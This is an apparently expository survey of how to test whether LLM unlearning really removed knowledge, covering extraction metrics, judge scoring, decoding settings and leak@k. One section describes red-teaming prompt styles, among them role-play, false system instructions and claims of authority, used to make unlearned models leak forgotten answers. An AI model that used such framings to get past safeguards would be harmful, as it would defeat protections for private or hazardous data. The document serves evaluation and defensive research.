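Jia and colleagues applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) with three forget sets, producing 18 unlearned models. The forget sets were a recent fantasy novel, toxic online comments and the biology material from WMDP. They scored each model with seven metrics, once on the forget set and once on its surrogate set. Most of the metrics use the probability of the text, and one of the others is the prompt-search metric described above.

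The two scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of the 126 comparisons. The surrogate sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set in 68 of those and more forgotten in nine. Of the 77, 38 came from the novel (out of a possible 42), 22 from the biology material and 17 from the comments. The prompt-search metric, the closest of the seven to an extraction test, was higher on the surrogates for all 18 models.

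It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from leftover knowledge. A language model wrote the surrogate sentences, and the filter favours those to which the model assigned high probability before unlearning. Any model may therefore predict them more easily than a novelist's prose. The comparison uses only the unlearned models' scores, so it can't separate leftover knowledge from easy text. Scoring both sets with a retrained reference model would separate the two.

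An earlier experiment in *The Erasure Illusion* has a clearer weakness. After the model unlearned the novel, sentences from the novel's fan fiction looked less forgotten the further they were from the novel in embedding space. But the model had also been trained on the fan fiction, and a model retrained without the novel would have learned those stories too. Retaining them is therefore not evidence that the model retained the novel.

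Surrogate sentences matter only when the aim is to remove knowledge, and Jia and colleagues limit their argument to that case. They argue that a metric should then report the worst result across the forget set and related text. When the aim is to delete one record, it is enough to test the record itself.

### Reformulated and role-framed questions

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested SimNPO on Llama-3.2-3B with the smallest TOFU forget set, which covers two authors and 40 questions. The unlearned model scored 0.999 on forget quality, the same TOFU score as before, where 1 is best, but it leaked answers in 74.7% of attacks. A second language model wrote the prompts in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions and multiple choice, and rewrote those that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how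 much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

The 74.7% is the average over eight styles and 40 questions, or 239 of 320 responses. The share of facts that leaked must be higher, since the most effective style alone succeeded on 85% of the questions. The attacker also got several chances by rewriting failed prompts, so the 74.7% isn't comparable to a success rate from single attempts.

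The framing seems to have contributed little. Asking the question directly, with a short request for a full factual answer, succeeded 80% of the time, the same as role-play. Multiple choice succeeded only 50% of the time. The contrast with forget quality may be due more to the limits of that score than to clever prompting. Forget quality compares probabilities without having the model answer the question, and a statistical test on only 40 questions can easily miss a difference.

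The threshold of 0.2 creates a larger problem. Gupta and colleagues had one person check ten responses, chosen for variety, who disagreed with the automatic decision on three. One unlearned model gave wrong occupations for an author's parents and another named the wrong genre, but they scored 0.739 and 0.213, so both counted as leaks. A response with wrong book titles scored 0.189 and counted as a failed attack, but so did a correct answer that scored 0.190. Ten selected cases can't give an error rate, but they show that a fluent invention can count as a leak, even though a model that never knew the author would also invent an answer.

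Some true answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City, as the surname suggests. Without a score for a model that never saw TOFU, we can't tell how much of the 74.7% comes from guessing. It's also unclear what a model trained on the invented authors scores before unlearning, because the paper gives 87.5% for the "unprotected base model" but doesn't state whether that model had trained on them. If it hadn't, 87.5% would be the score from guessing, and all four unlearned models would fall below it.

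The responses do include real leaks. One model still stated that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, and another reproduced a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Neither is likely to be a guess. The number of real leaks among the 239 successes for SimNPO is unknown.

Peleg and colleagues give a better estimate of how much special framings add. After testing direct, indirect and reverse questions, they tried role-play, other known ways around refusals, and questions in French and Spanish. For Llama-3.2-3B and a Ministral model of the same size, these additions raised the share of facts recovered by at least one prompt by no more than two percentage points. A tester with a limited budget should probably try varied plain questions before elaborate framings, at least for small models like these.

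Gupta and colleagues also recovered little through translation alone. They counted 33 of 1,116 responses to questions in seven other languages as leaks. But they scored these responses by word overlap and reported no figure for the model before unlearning. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which might reflect the scoring as much as what the models retained.

### A procedure

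The tester should choose the prompt families, the number of prompts in each and the prefix lengths before looking at any results. SimNPO's success rates ranged from 50% to 85% across the eight prompt styles, so a tester who chose a style after seeing the results could report a figure from either end of that range.

Some prompts must stay out of both the unlearning data and the search for good settings. These should at least be new paraphrases, preferably written by a different person or language model than the training prompts. It is safer to also hold out at least one entire family of prompts, because NPO did much better on reverse questions once its training included that kind. If a developer uses the held-out prompts to improve the method, the final test needs new ones.

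The tester then runs the same prompts on the base model and on a model that never saw the text. If no such model exists, questions about similar invented people can at least show how often the tested model guesses right. The tester should set aside the items that the base model fails under every prompt and report how many there were.

The results should include both the extraction rate for each family of prompts and the share of items that at least one prompt recovered, because these can differ widely. Suppose a test uses five families on ten facts, and each family recovers a different two. Each family's extraction rate is then 20%, and so is the average, although the prompts together recovered all ten facts.

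A tester who reports the worst-case figure for the unlearned model also has to report it for a model never trained on the facts, to serve as a floor. Peleg and colleagues tested each fact with about 90 prompts, counting different wordings and versions with and without sample questions in front. If a model that never knew the facts guessed right on 1% of prompts, independently, it would get at least one prompt right for about 60% of the facts and so appear to know them. Real guesses depend on one another, so the true floor would be lower.

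## Scoring whether forgotten text was extracted

After running the prompts, the tester needs a rule to decide how much of the forgotten text the model has produced. Some rules check the model's top prediction at each position of the true text. Others compare what the model writes with the true text, by wording or by meaning. The choice of rule matters because the same model can score 0.7 under one and 0 under another.

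### Scores based on hits and misses

Under teacher forcing, a position in the true text is a hit if the model's most probable token is the true one, and a miss otherwise. Several scores use only this sequence of hits and misses.

The strictest score is exact suffix match. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split passages from a model's training data into a prefix of 64 tokens and a suffix of 48. They gave the model the prefix and checked whether greedy decoding produced the suffix. Each passage scores 1 or 0, so a model that gets 47 of the 48 tokens right scores the same as one that gets none.

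Memorization accuracy (MA), one of the two scores that Jang and colleagues used in 2022, gives partial credit. For a text of T tokens:

MA = number of hits / (T − 1)

The divisor is T − 1 because the first token in a text has no context before it. Exact memorization (EM) is the same share computed for the answer to a question. The question gives the model context for the answer's first token too, so EM divides by T.

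Both scores also rise when the model predicts easy words correctly. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing passwords and personal details from models that write code, gives the example of a comment that credits a program called EasyBuild to "the HPC team". The model's top token is right at 6 of 11 positions, so MA is 0.55. The model correctly predicts "is", "part", "of", "by", "the" and "team" but misses both names.

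Extraction strength (ES) measures how much of the answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest. If k is the smallest number of answer tokens after which greedy decoding produces the remainder exactly, then:

ES = 1 − k/T

A model scores 1 if it recites the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 if it gets the last token wrong even when given all the others.

Following this definition literally, the tester would try k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, with a new generation each time. A single teacher-forced pass gives the same result. Suppose the tester supplies the first k tokens. Greedy decoding then writes the model's top token for position k + 1. If that is a hit, the text so far is still the true text, so the model makes its next prediction in the same context as under teacher forcing. The same holds at every later position until the first miss, where the output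 departs from the true text and the completion fails. The completion therefore succeeds exactly when every position after k is a hit. The smallest such k is the position of the last miss, or 0 if there are no misses, which gives:

ES = number of hits after the last miss / T

The same pass also gives the exact suffix match, which is 1 when all 48 suffix positions are hits.

The shortcut works only for plain greedy decoding, without sampling or a penalty on repeated words. The tester should give the model tokens rather than text, because tokenizing a shortened text again may split it differently at the cut. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can lead to different choices in the single pass and in generation, so generating a few dozen completions is a useful check.

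### A ten-token example

Suppose the question is "What did Captain Varga do before every crossing?" and each word of the answer is one token. The model gets the tokens at positions 3 and 7 wrong.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True token | She | fed | the | gulls | at | Aldermoor | pier | before | every | crossing |
| Top token | She | fed | some | gulls | at | Aldermoor | harbour | before | every | crossing |

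Eight of the ten tokens are hits, so EM is 0.8. The last miss is at position 7 and three hits follow it, so ES is 0.3. If the model's top token at position 10 were "voyage" instead of "crossing", EM would fall to 0.7 and ES to 0.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, criticise ES for this behaviour, because a model that gets only the last token wrong has the same ES as a model that gets everything wrong. They note that a different name near the end, or a different punctuation mark, can cause the same problem. In the comment about EasyBuild, for example, the model's top token is a comma where the text has its closing full stop, so ES would be 0 however well the model knew the rest.

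EM corrects this fault, and the same pass produces both scores. ES can never exceed EM, because the hits after the last miss are a subset of all the hits. A wide gap between them means that the model still reproduces much of the wording, but in pieces.

EM has the opposite weakness, because teacher forcing supplies the correct token after every miss. A model that misses every second token has an EM of 0.5, but someone without the text would get no more than a word of it before the model went wrong. In the table, an EM of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model would write 80% of the answer by itself, because after "She fed some" it would continue from its own words.

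EM cannot detect a fact that a model has kept after losing the original wording, so Yüce and colleagues pair ES with a judge model. They tested eight unlearning methods on 10% of TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, which had an ES of 0.706 on the forget set before unlearning. Their own method, ATWU, lowered ES to 0.035, and FUNDIAL lowered it to 0.047. The judge's scores fell by 84% for ATWU but by only 41% for FUNDIAL, which ranked third of the eight methods by ES but seventh by the judge.

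The scoring rule probably explains only part of this difference. ES used the original questions, while the judge's figure is the worst result over several paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers placed in front. The researchers also tuned the methods by ES, because one full evaluation with the judge cost about $180, so every method's settings favoured a good ES. Running both scores on the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from ES requiring an exact match.

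ES can also be above zero when the model knows nothing. In the example, the three words that give an ES of 0.3 all appear in the question. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on TOFU without 20 of the authors, then applied unlearning methods to facts about those authors, which the model had never learned. ES was 0.112 after NPO and 0.032 after RMU. The eight methods that Yüce and colleagues compared had final ES values between 0.035 and 0.190. They used a different model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but small differences in ES near zero may be weak evidence of what a model still knows.

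### Differences in counting

Papers define k differently. Yüce and colleagues define k as the number of answer tokens supplied, from 0 to T. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, define k as the earliest position at which the model's continuation matches the rest of the answer. In the ten-token example, that position is 8 if numbering starts at 1, which gives an ES of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A perfectly memorised ten-token answer would score 0.9 instead of 1. Numbering from 0 gives the same scores as counting supplied tokens.

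MA has a similar problem. The formula in Jang and colleagues' paper sums over positions 1 to T − 1, so it includes the first token, which has no earlier tokens to predict it from, and leaves out the last. Chu and colleagues sum over positions 2 to T, and both formulas divide by T − 1. A tester can catch most such errors by running the code on a made-up sequence with no misses and on another with a single miss at the end.

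None of these scores measures how close a miss was. A model that ranks the true token second with a probability of 0.49 scores the same as one that gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The geometric mean of the true tokens' probabilities, exp((1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)), distinguishes the two cases and can be computed from the same forward pass.

### Scores that compare wording

Jang and colleagues' other score, extraction likelihood (EL), uses text that the model generates. The tester gives the model every possible prefix of the passage in turn and lets it continue greedily for up to as many tokens as remain. For each continuation, the tester finds the share of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that also occur somewhere in the true remainder. EL is the average of these shares over the prefixes:

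EL_n = (1 / (T − n)) × Σ (shared n-grams / n-grams in the continuation)

For the comment about EasyBuild, Chu and colleagues set n to 3. Given only the word "This", the model continues "program is part of pyNLO, which is created by the". Two of the nine 3-grams in this continuation, "is part of" and "created by the", match the comment, so the overlap is 0.22. The average over nine prefixes is 0.109, and every match comes from those two phrases.

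Longer n-grams filter out much of this common wording. For CodeParrot-small, EL on code files outside its training data was 17.7% with n = 3, 10.8% with n = 5 and 5.5% with n = 10. The MA of the five models in the study ranged from 41% to 54% on unseen code, so an MA of 50% on a forgotten file may not be evidence that the file is still memorized.

Jang and colleagues used n = 10 on passages of 200 tokens, which takes about 190 generations per passage, compared with one pass for MA. EL also depends on when the model stops writing, because the divisor is the number of n-grams in the model's own continuation. A model that writes ten correct tokens and stops gets the full score for that prefix, even if the original passage continues for a hundred more. A model that stops after nine tokens produces no 10-grams, so the tester has to choose what to record. Zero is the natural choice for an extraction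 score, but the tester should state it, because unlearned models often cut their answers short.

ROUGE-L suits short answers better. Its recall form, which Lee, Kim and Jo use, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the true answer:

ROUGE-L recall = longest common subsequence / length of the true answer

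Shared wording can raise this score for a wrong answer. Suppose the model outputs "She checked the ropes before every crossing" about Captain Varga. Five of the ten words in the true answer appear in order ("She", "the", "before", "every" and "crossing"), so the score is 0.5. The reply "Feeding the gulls" is correct but scores only 0.2. Recall also doesn't penalize extra text, so a long response can match words by chance.

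This probably explains much of ROUGE-L's high floor on TOFU. A simple remedy is to score only the words that state the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo did this for their own measure, which works on the model's internal activations, because a model can predict standard phrases without knowing the author. They had GPT-5.2 mark where the fact begins in each of 400 TOFU answers, so that the measure counts "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" but not "The author's full name is". The same split works for EM and ROUGE-L. Scoring only "gulls" gives the answer about the ropes 0 and the short correct answer 1.

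ROUGE-L can fall for reasons other than forgetting. Lee, Kim and Jo stored the weights of their unlearned models at 4-bit precision, which makes a model smaller and can make its writing worse. ROUGE-L and ES dropped for many of the models, although they had done no further unlearning.

Edit distance is useful for near-verbatim copies of longer passages. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

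similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

If the model writes the whole answer about the captain but ends it with "voyage", the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.9. If it writes "She always fed the gulls" and continues correctly, the distance is again 1, even though every word after "She" shifts by one position. Unlike ROUGE-L recall, edit distance penalizes extra text. A pass mark of 0.9 would allow four substitutions in a 48-token suffix. That seems reasonable for a copyright claim, but in a privacy case one of those four tokens could be the name or number that mattered.

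### Scores that compare meaning

An entailment score uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. The tester gives the model the response and the forgotten fact, and the score is the model's probability that the fact follows from the response. "Feeding the gulls" should score high when read together with the question, and the answer about the ropes should score low.

Checking whether the true answer follows from the model's output can miss partial leaks. The output "She fed the gulls" doesn't imply the full answer about Aldermoor pier, so it scores low even though it contains the main fact. Checking whether the output follows from the true answer is worse, because an output as vague as "She was at a pier" would pass. It is better to split the true answer into single claims, such as that she fed gulls and that she did so at Aldermoor, and check whether each one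 follows from the output.

Entailment can also miss a leak phrased as a denial. "She never fed the gulls at Aldermoor pier" contradicts the fact, so it scores close to zero, but a model that had lost the text would be unlikely to write it. ROUGE-L recall would give it 0.7, because it contains seven of the ten words in the true text, in order.

A judge model can follow more detailed instructions than an entailment model. Yüce and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to grade each response from 0 to 1 under a fixed rubric, given the question and the true answer. They report the fall in the average grade relative to the original model, because a final grade of 0.2 is a good result if the model began at 0.9 and a mediocre one if it began at 0.4. They take a grade of zero to mean complete forgetting, so any answer that an untrained model could guess counts as knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

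An average grade is also ambiguous, since 0.2 could mean either that one response in five revealed everything or that every response was slightly right. A pass mark distinguishes these cases, but the extraction rate then depends heavily on where the mark is set. If a judge gives ten responses the grades 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.19, 0.21, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.74 and 0.95, the extraction rate is 60% with a pass mark of 0.2, 30% with 0.4 and 20% with 0.5.

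Sometimes no pass mark can separate correct answers from wrong ones. In Gupta and colleagues' hand check, the judge had graded one correct answer below two wrong ones, so any pass mark low enough to count the correct answer would also count both wrong ones. Changing the pass mark can't fix this kind of grading error.

The tester should therefore label a random sample of responses by hand, choose the pass mark on one half and measure the judge's errors on the other. The error rates then allow a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

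true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 30% of all responses, and the labelled sample shows that it flags 90% of real leaks and 15% of other responses, the corrected leak rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. Fluent inventions are harder to grade than refusals or nonsense, so the judge's error rates will differ between unlearning methods. The sample should therefore include responses from every model being compared.

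### From item scores to an extraction rate

The extraction rate is the share of items whose score reaches the pass mark. Every score except exact suffix match requires choosing that mark. One option is to base it on scores for texts the model never saw. Jang and colleagues used the average of these scores, which works as a target for a whole forget set but is strict for single items, because roughly half of unseen passages will score above it. Using the 95th percentile instead would count only about 5% of unseen passages as extracted.

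The unseen text has to resemble the forget set. Chu and colleagues had Python text to be forgotten, but they chose comparison files in programming languages missing from the training data, such as Ruby and Rust, to be sure that their older models had never seen them. A model trained on Python will probably predict new Python better than Ruby, so their pass marks may be too low and may count some ordinary predictions as memorisation.

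The tester should then compare each item before and after unlearning. Here is an invented result for 100 items:

| | Extracted after unlearning | Not extracted after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted before | 28 | 32 |
| Not extracted before | 2 | 38 |

The extraction rate fell from 60% to 30% of the 100 items, but that rate counts 40 items that couldn't be extracted even before unlearning. Of the 60 that could, 28 (47%) could still be extracted afterward. The two items extracted only after unlearning are worth checking, since they may be lucky guesses or a sign that the scoring is noisy.

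Pairing usually makes the estimate of the drop more precise, because items that are easy to extract from one model tend to be easy to extract from the other. If b items were extracted only before, c only after, and N is the total:

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With b = 32, c = 2 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 20 to 40 percentage points. Treating the two rates as coming from separate sets of items would widen it to between 17 and 43 points. For scores that aren't simply pass or fail, the tester subtracts one score from the other for each item, then divides the standard deviation of the differences by √N to get the standard error.

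This formula is unreliable when the counts are very small. If none of 40 items was extracted, the formula gives a standard error of zero for the remaining rate, but a true rate of up to about 7% is consistent with that result. If none of 400 was extracted, that upper limit falls below 1%.

These intervals describe uncertainty about other items of the same kind. If the forget set lists every text to be removed, and the tester ran all of them with greedy decoding, then zero out of 40 is the exact result for those prompts. The interval matters when the 40 are a sample, such as a few dozen questions used to represent a whole novel.

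Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In TOFU, a model that remembers one fact about an author is more likely to remember the others. With m questions per author and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so even a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 2.9, and the 40 questions in the smallest forget set provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Different wordings of the same question are even more closely related. Gupta and colleagues' 320 responses for each model repeat the same 40 questions, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be far too narrow.

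The usual remedy is a bootstrap over authors. The tester draws authors at random with replacement, keeps all the questions and prompts for each one, recalculates the extraction rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates is the confidence interval. This works reasonably well for the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set, but with only two authors, no method can estimate how the result would carry over to a third.

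## Choosing decoding settings and the number of samples

An extraction test that generates text needs a rule for picking tokens from the model's distribution and a limit on the number of tries. Both affect the result. Unlearning benchmarks mostly use greedy decoding with one try per prompt, which takes little compute and gives the same output every time. But deployed chatbots usually sample their answers, and a user who gets a wrong answer can ask again.

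### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature, written T, makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the program divides each logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

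At temperature T = 1, the program samples from the model's own distribution. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Raising T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and raise the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they sum to 1. Suppose the 40 most probable tokens hold 98% of the probability at each position. Top-k sampling with k = 40 then makes a 50-token passage about 2.7 times as likely if every token in it ranks among the top 40, and impossible to generate if any token ranks lower.

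The table gives the probability of sampling each of two invented 50-token passages in full. To keep the arithmetic simple, only one other token is possible at each position. In the first passage, every true token has a probability of 0.9. In the second, one true token has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the alternative, and the other 49 true tokens each have 0.999.

| Setting | Every token at 0.9 | One token at 0.45 |
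|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| T = 1 | 0.5% | 43% |
| T = 0.5 | 54% | 40% |
| T = 0.2 | 99.9% | 27% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.8 | 100% | 45% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the first passage more likely, because each true token is already the most likely one, and makes the second passage less likely. No setting gives the highest extraction rate for every passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, saw this on Enron emails with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They counted a passage as extracted if it had at least a 10% chance of appearing in the tries allowed. With one try per passage, k = 2 extracted more than k = 40, but with many tries k = 40 extracted more.

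### Greedy decoding errs both ways

Greedy decoding always reproduces the first passage, though a user who samples at T = 1 would see it about once in 200 tries. The same user would see the second passage in 43% of tries, but greedy decoding never reproduces it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use the first case to show how small the product of a passage's token probabilities normally is.

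Real text can come close to the second case. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B ranks the true token first at 49 of 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token at that position and doesn't return to the text, but top-k sampling with k = 40 produces all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time.

On 10,000 Enron passages, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling could eventually produce 9.04%. But sampling needs more than 17 tries per passage to match the greedy rate if a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing in those tries. The decoding method can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but under sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of tries.

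Missed extractions are the greater worry after unlearning, because a method may only lower the true token's probability to just below a rival's. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked an unlearned model for the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland and sampled 500 answers. The correct answer was £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the first digit a probability of only 0.18, but later characters had probabilities of up to 0.86. Once sampling produced the first digit, the rest usually followed. These figures are averages over only two leaking answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

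### How many tries an exact passage takes

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n tries produce it at least once with probability p or more. (This p has nothing to do with top-p.) Let q be the probability that a single try produces the passage. One try fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the condition is:

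1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

Rearranging gives (1 − q)^n ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q = 0.01, it takes 69 tries to have a 50% chance of seeing the passage and 230 to have a 90% chance. For a 50% chance, the first passage in the table takes 135 tries and the second takes two.

The tester can compute q without generating any text, because q is the product of the true tokens' probabilities, each given the true text before it:

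1. Run the model once over the prefix and the passage under teacher forcing, and store the logits at every position.
2. At each position in the passage, apply the temperature, top-k and top-p to the logits.
3. Take the logarithm of the resulting probability of the true token. If top-k or top-p has removed that token, q is 0.
4. Add up the logarithms and exponentiate the sum.

The same pass also gives EM and ES. A tester can reuse the stored logits for any other decoding settings or any other split into prefix and passage, so comparing dozens of settings takes almost no extra computation. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed probabilities.

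Under plain sampling, q is never zero, so any passage can be extracted with enough tries. The tester therefore needs to set a minimum q for a passage to count as extractable. Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave this minimum open, since a rate that is harmless for stock phrases may be unacceptable for personal details. One approach they suggest is to base it on how many queries an attacker could afford or a rate limit would allow.

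In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues set the minimum q at 0.1% for 50-token passages, at which 693 tries give an even chance of producing the passage at least once. To check that chance alone could not reach this level, they ran Llama 3.1 models on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in the book they describe in most detail had a q above 10^−13 percent. A model that never saw the text therefore has practically no chance of reproducing a passage of this length exactly.

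The share of a book that counts as extractable depends on the minimum set for q, the probability that a single sample reproduces a passage. With Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that passages with a q of at least 1% cover 91% of the first Harry Potter novel. The share falls to 75% at a minimum of 10% and to 43% at 50%. A passage exactly at the minimum has an even chance of being reproduced after about 69 tries at 1%, seven at 10% and one at 50%.

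### Near copies

A model that changes one word of a passage has still leaked it, but q measures only the chance of producing the exact text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact passage 14.3% of the time, and two close variants 14.8% and 6.7% of the time, so the chance of getting an exact or near copy is at least 35.8%.

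The tester can't add up the probabilities of all such variants, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion that differ in at most two tokens. Sampling avoids listing them but takes far more compute than a single pass. If near copies have a total probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples, which yield about 100 hits and a standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

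Cooper and colleagues propose a method based on beam search that takes less compute than drawing many samples. At each step, the program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations by every token that top-k allows, then keeps the best 20. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the passage. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near copy, because it leaves out any that the search missed. For one passage and Llama 2 7B, the bound was 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples and took about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

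A high value of this bound shows that the passage is still extractable after unlearning, but a value near zero does not rule out a leak. Unlearning may have spread the remaining probability over many variants, none of which ranked high enough for the search to keep.

### Leak@k and its estimator

When the tester cares about a fact in any wording, the number of acceptable answers has no limit, and sampling is the only option. Reisizadeh and colleagues score each sampled answer from 0 to 1 with any of the usual measures, such as ROUGE-L or entailment, and define leak@k as the expected value of the highest score among k answers:

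leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

With a pass-or-fail score, this equals 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is now the probability that one answer reveals the fact in any form.

To estimate it, the tester draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that leak. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain no leak. The estimate is the share of choices with at least one:

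leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is unbiased because any k of the answers are k independent draws. Each set of k answers has probability (1 − q)^k of containing no leak, so the fraction of all such sets with no leak has expected value (1 − q)^k.

With 4 leaking answers among 200, leak@1 is 0.02. For k = 64, the share of 64-answer subsets with no leak is (136 × 135 × 134 × 133) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197), or 0.21, so leak@64 is about 0.79. Putting the observed rate of 0.02 into 1 − (1 − q)^64 gives 0.73. This estimate is too low on average because the curve flattens as q rises, so overestimating q raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

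For graded scores, the leak@k estimate is the average of the highest scores in every possible set of k answers. If three answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the leak@2 estimate is about 0.67.

An unbiased estimate can be very uncertain for a single question. Four leaks in 200 answers are consistent with a q between about 0.5% and 5%, which puts leak@64 between 0.30 and 0.96. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate of leak@128 is zero, but a true value of 0.85 is also consistent with the data. Averages over hundreds of questions vary much less. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one TOFU evaluation 25 times with new random seeds, the average at k = 128 had a standard deviation of 0.007.

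### Results on unlearned models

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles and Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from WMDP. They chose values for temperature and top-p from 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. For each question, they drew 200 answers and computed leak@k for values of k from 1 to 128.

Leakage rose with k for nearly every method and setting, except where top-p was low. On TOFU, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made almost no difference while top-p stayed at 0.2, but raising top-p to 1 caused forgotten answers to leak even at a temperature of 0.2. The paper concludes that top-p is the main driver of leakage. This result partly reflects the values tested. A top-p of 0.2 removes every token except the most likely one whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, so it is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.2 is less restrictive.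 If two tokens have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one is still sampled 27% of the time.

The next table shows leak@k on the 400 TOFU questions about the 20 forgotten authors, with temperature and top-p both set to 1 and entailment as the score. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO changes how NPO balances forgetting against retaining, and NPO+ENT adds a term that makes the model's predictions more certain. LoUK comes from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*. PMC retrains the model on its own answers, selected by a preference model.

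| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
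| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

The retrained reference in the second row never learned about these authors, yet its leak@128 is 0.622. BLUR-NPO scores lower at every k, so its scores are no evidence that the model still knows the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from these results that unlearning gives only an "illusion" of forgetting, which is hard to accept as it stands.

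The same thing happened on the news articles. One question asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, the retrained reference gave unrelated codes, but one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669. It had not trained on the article, so the answer was either a guess or came from other training data. The paper still counts such answers as failed unlearning when they come from the unlearned models.

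The table still gives clear evidence that some knowledge remains after both NPO and GradDiff. On a scale where the retrained reference is 0% and the base model is 100%, NPO scores 31% at k = 1 and 47% at k = 128, and GradDiff scores about 80% at k = 128.

The floor also can't be calculated from a single-try rate. If the retrained reference had a 16.9% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get practically all of them within 64 tries, but its leak@64 is only 0.565. Its chance must vary widely between questions and be close to zero on some. The tester therefore has to measure the floor at the same k as the test.

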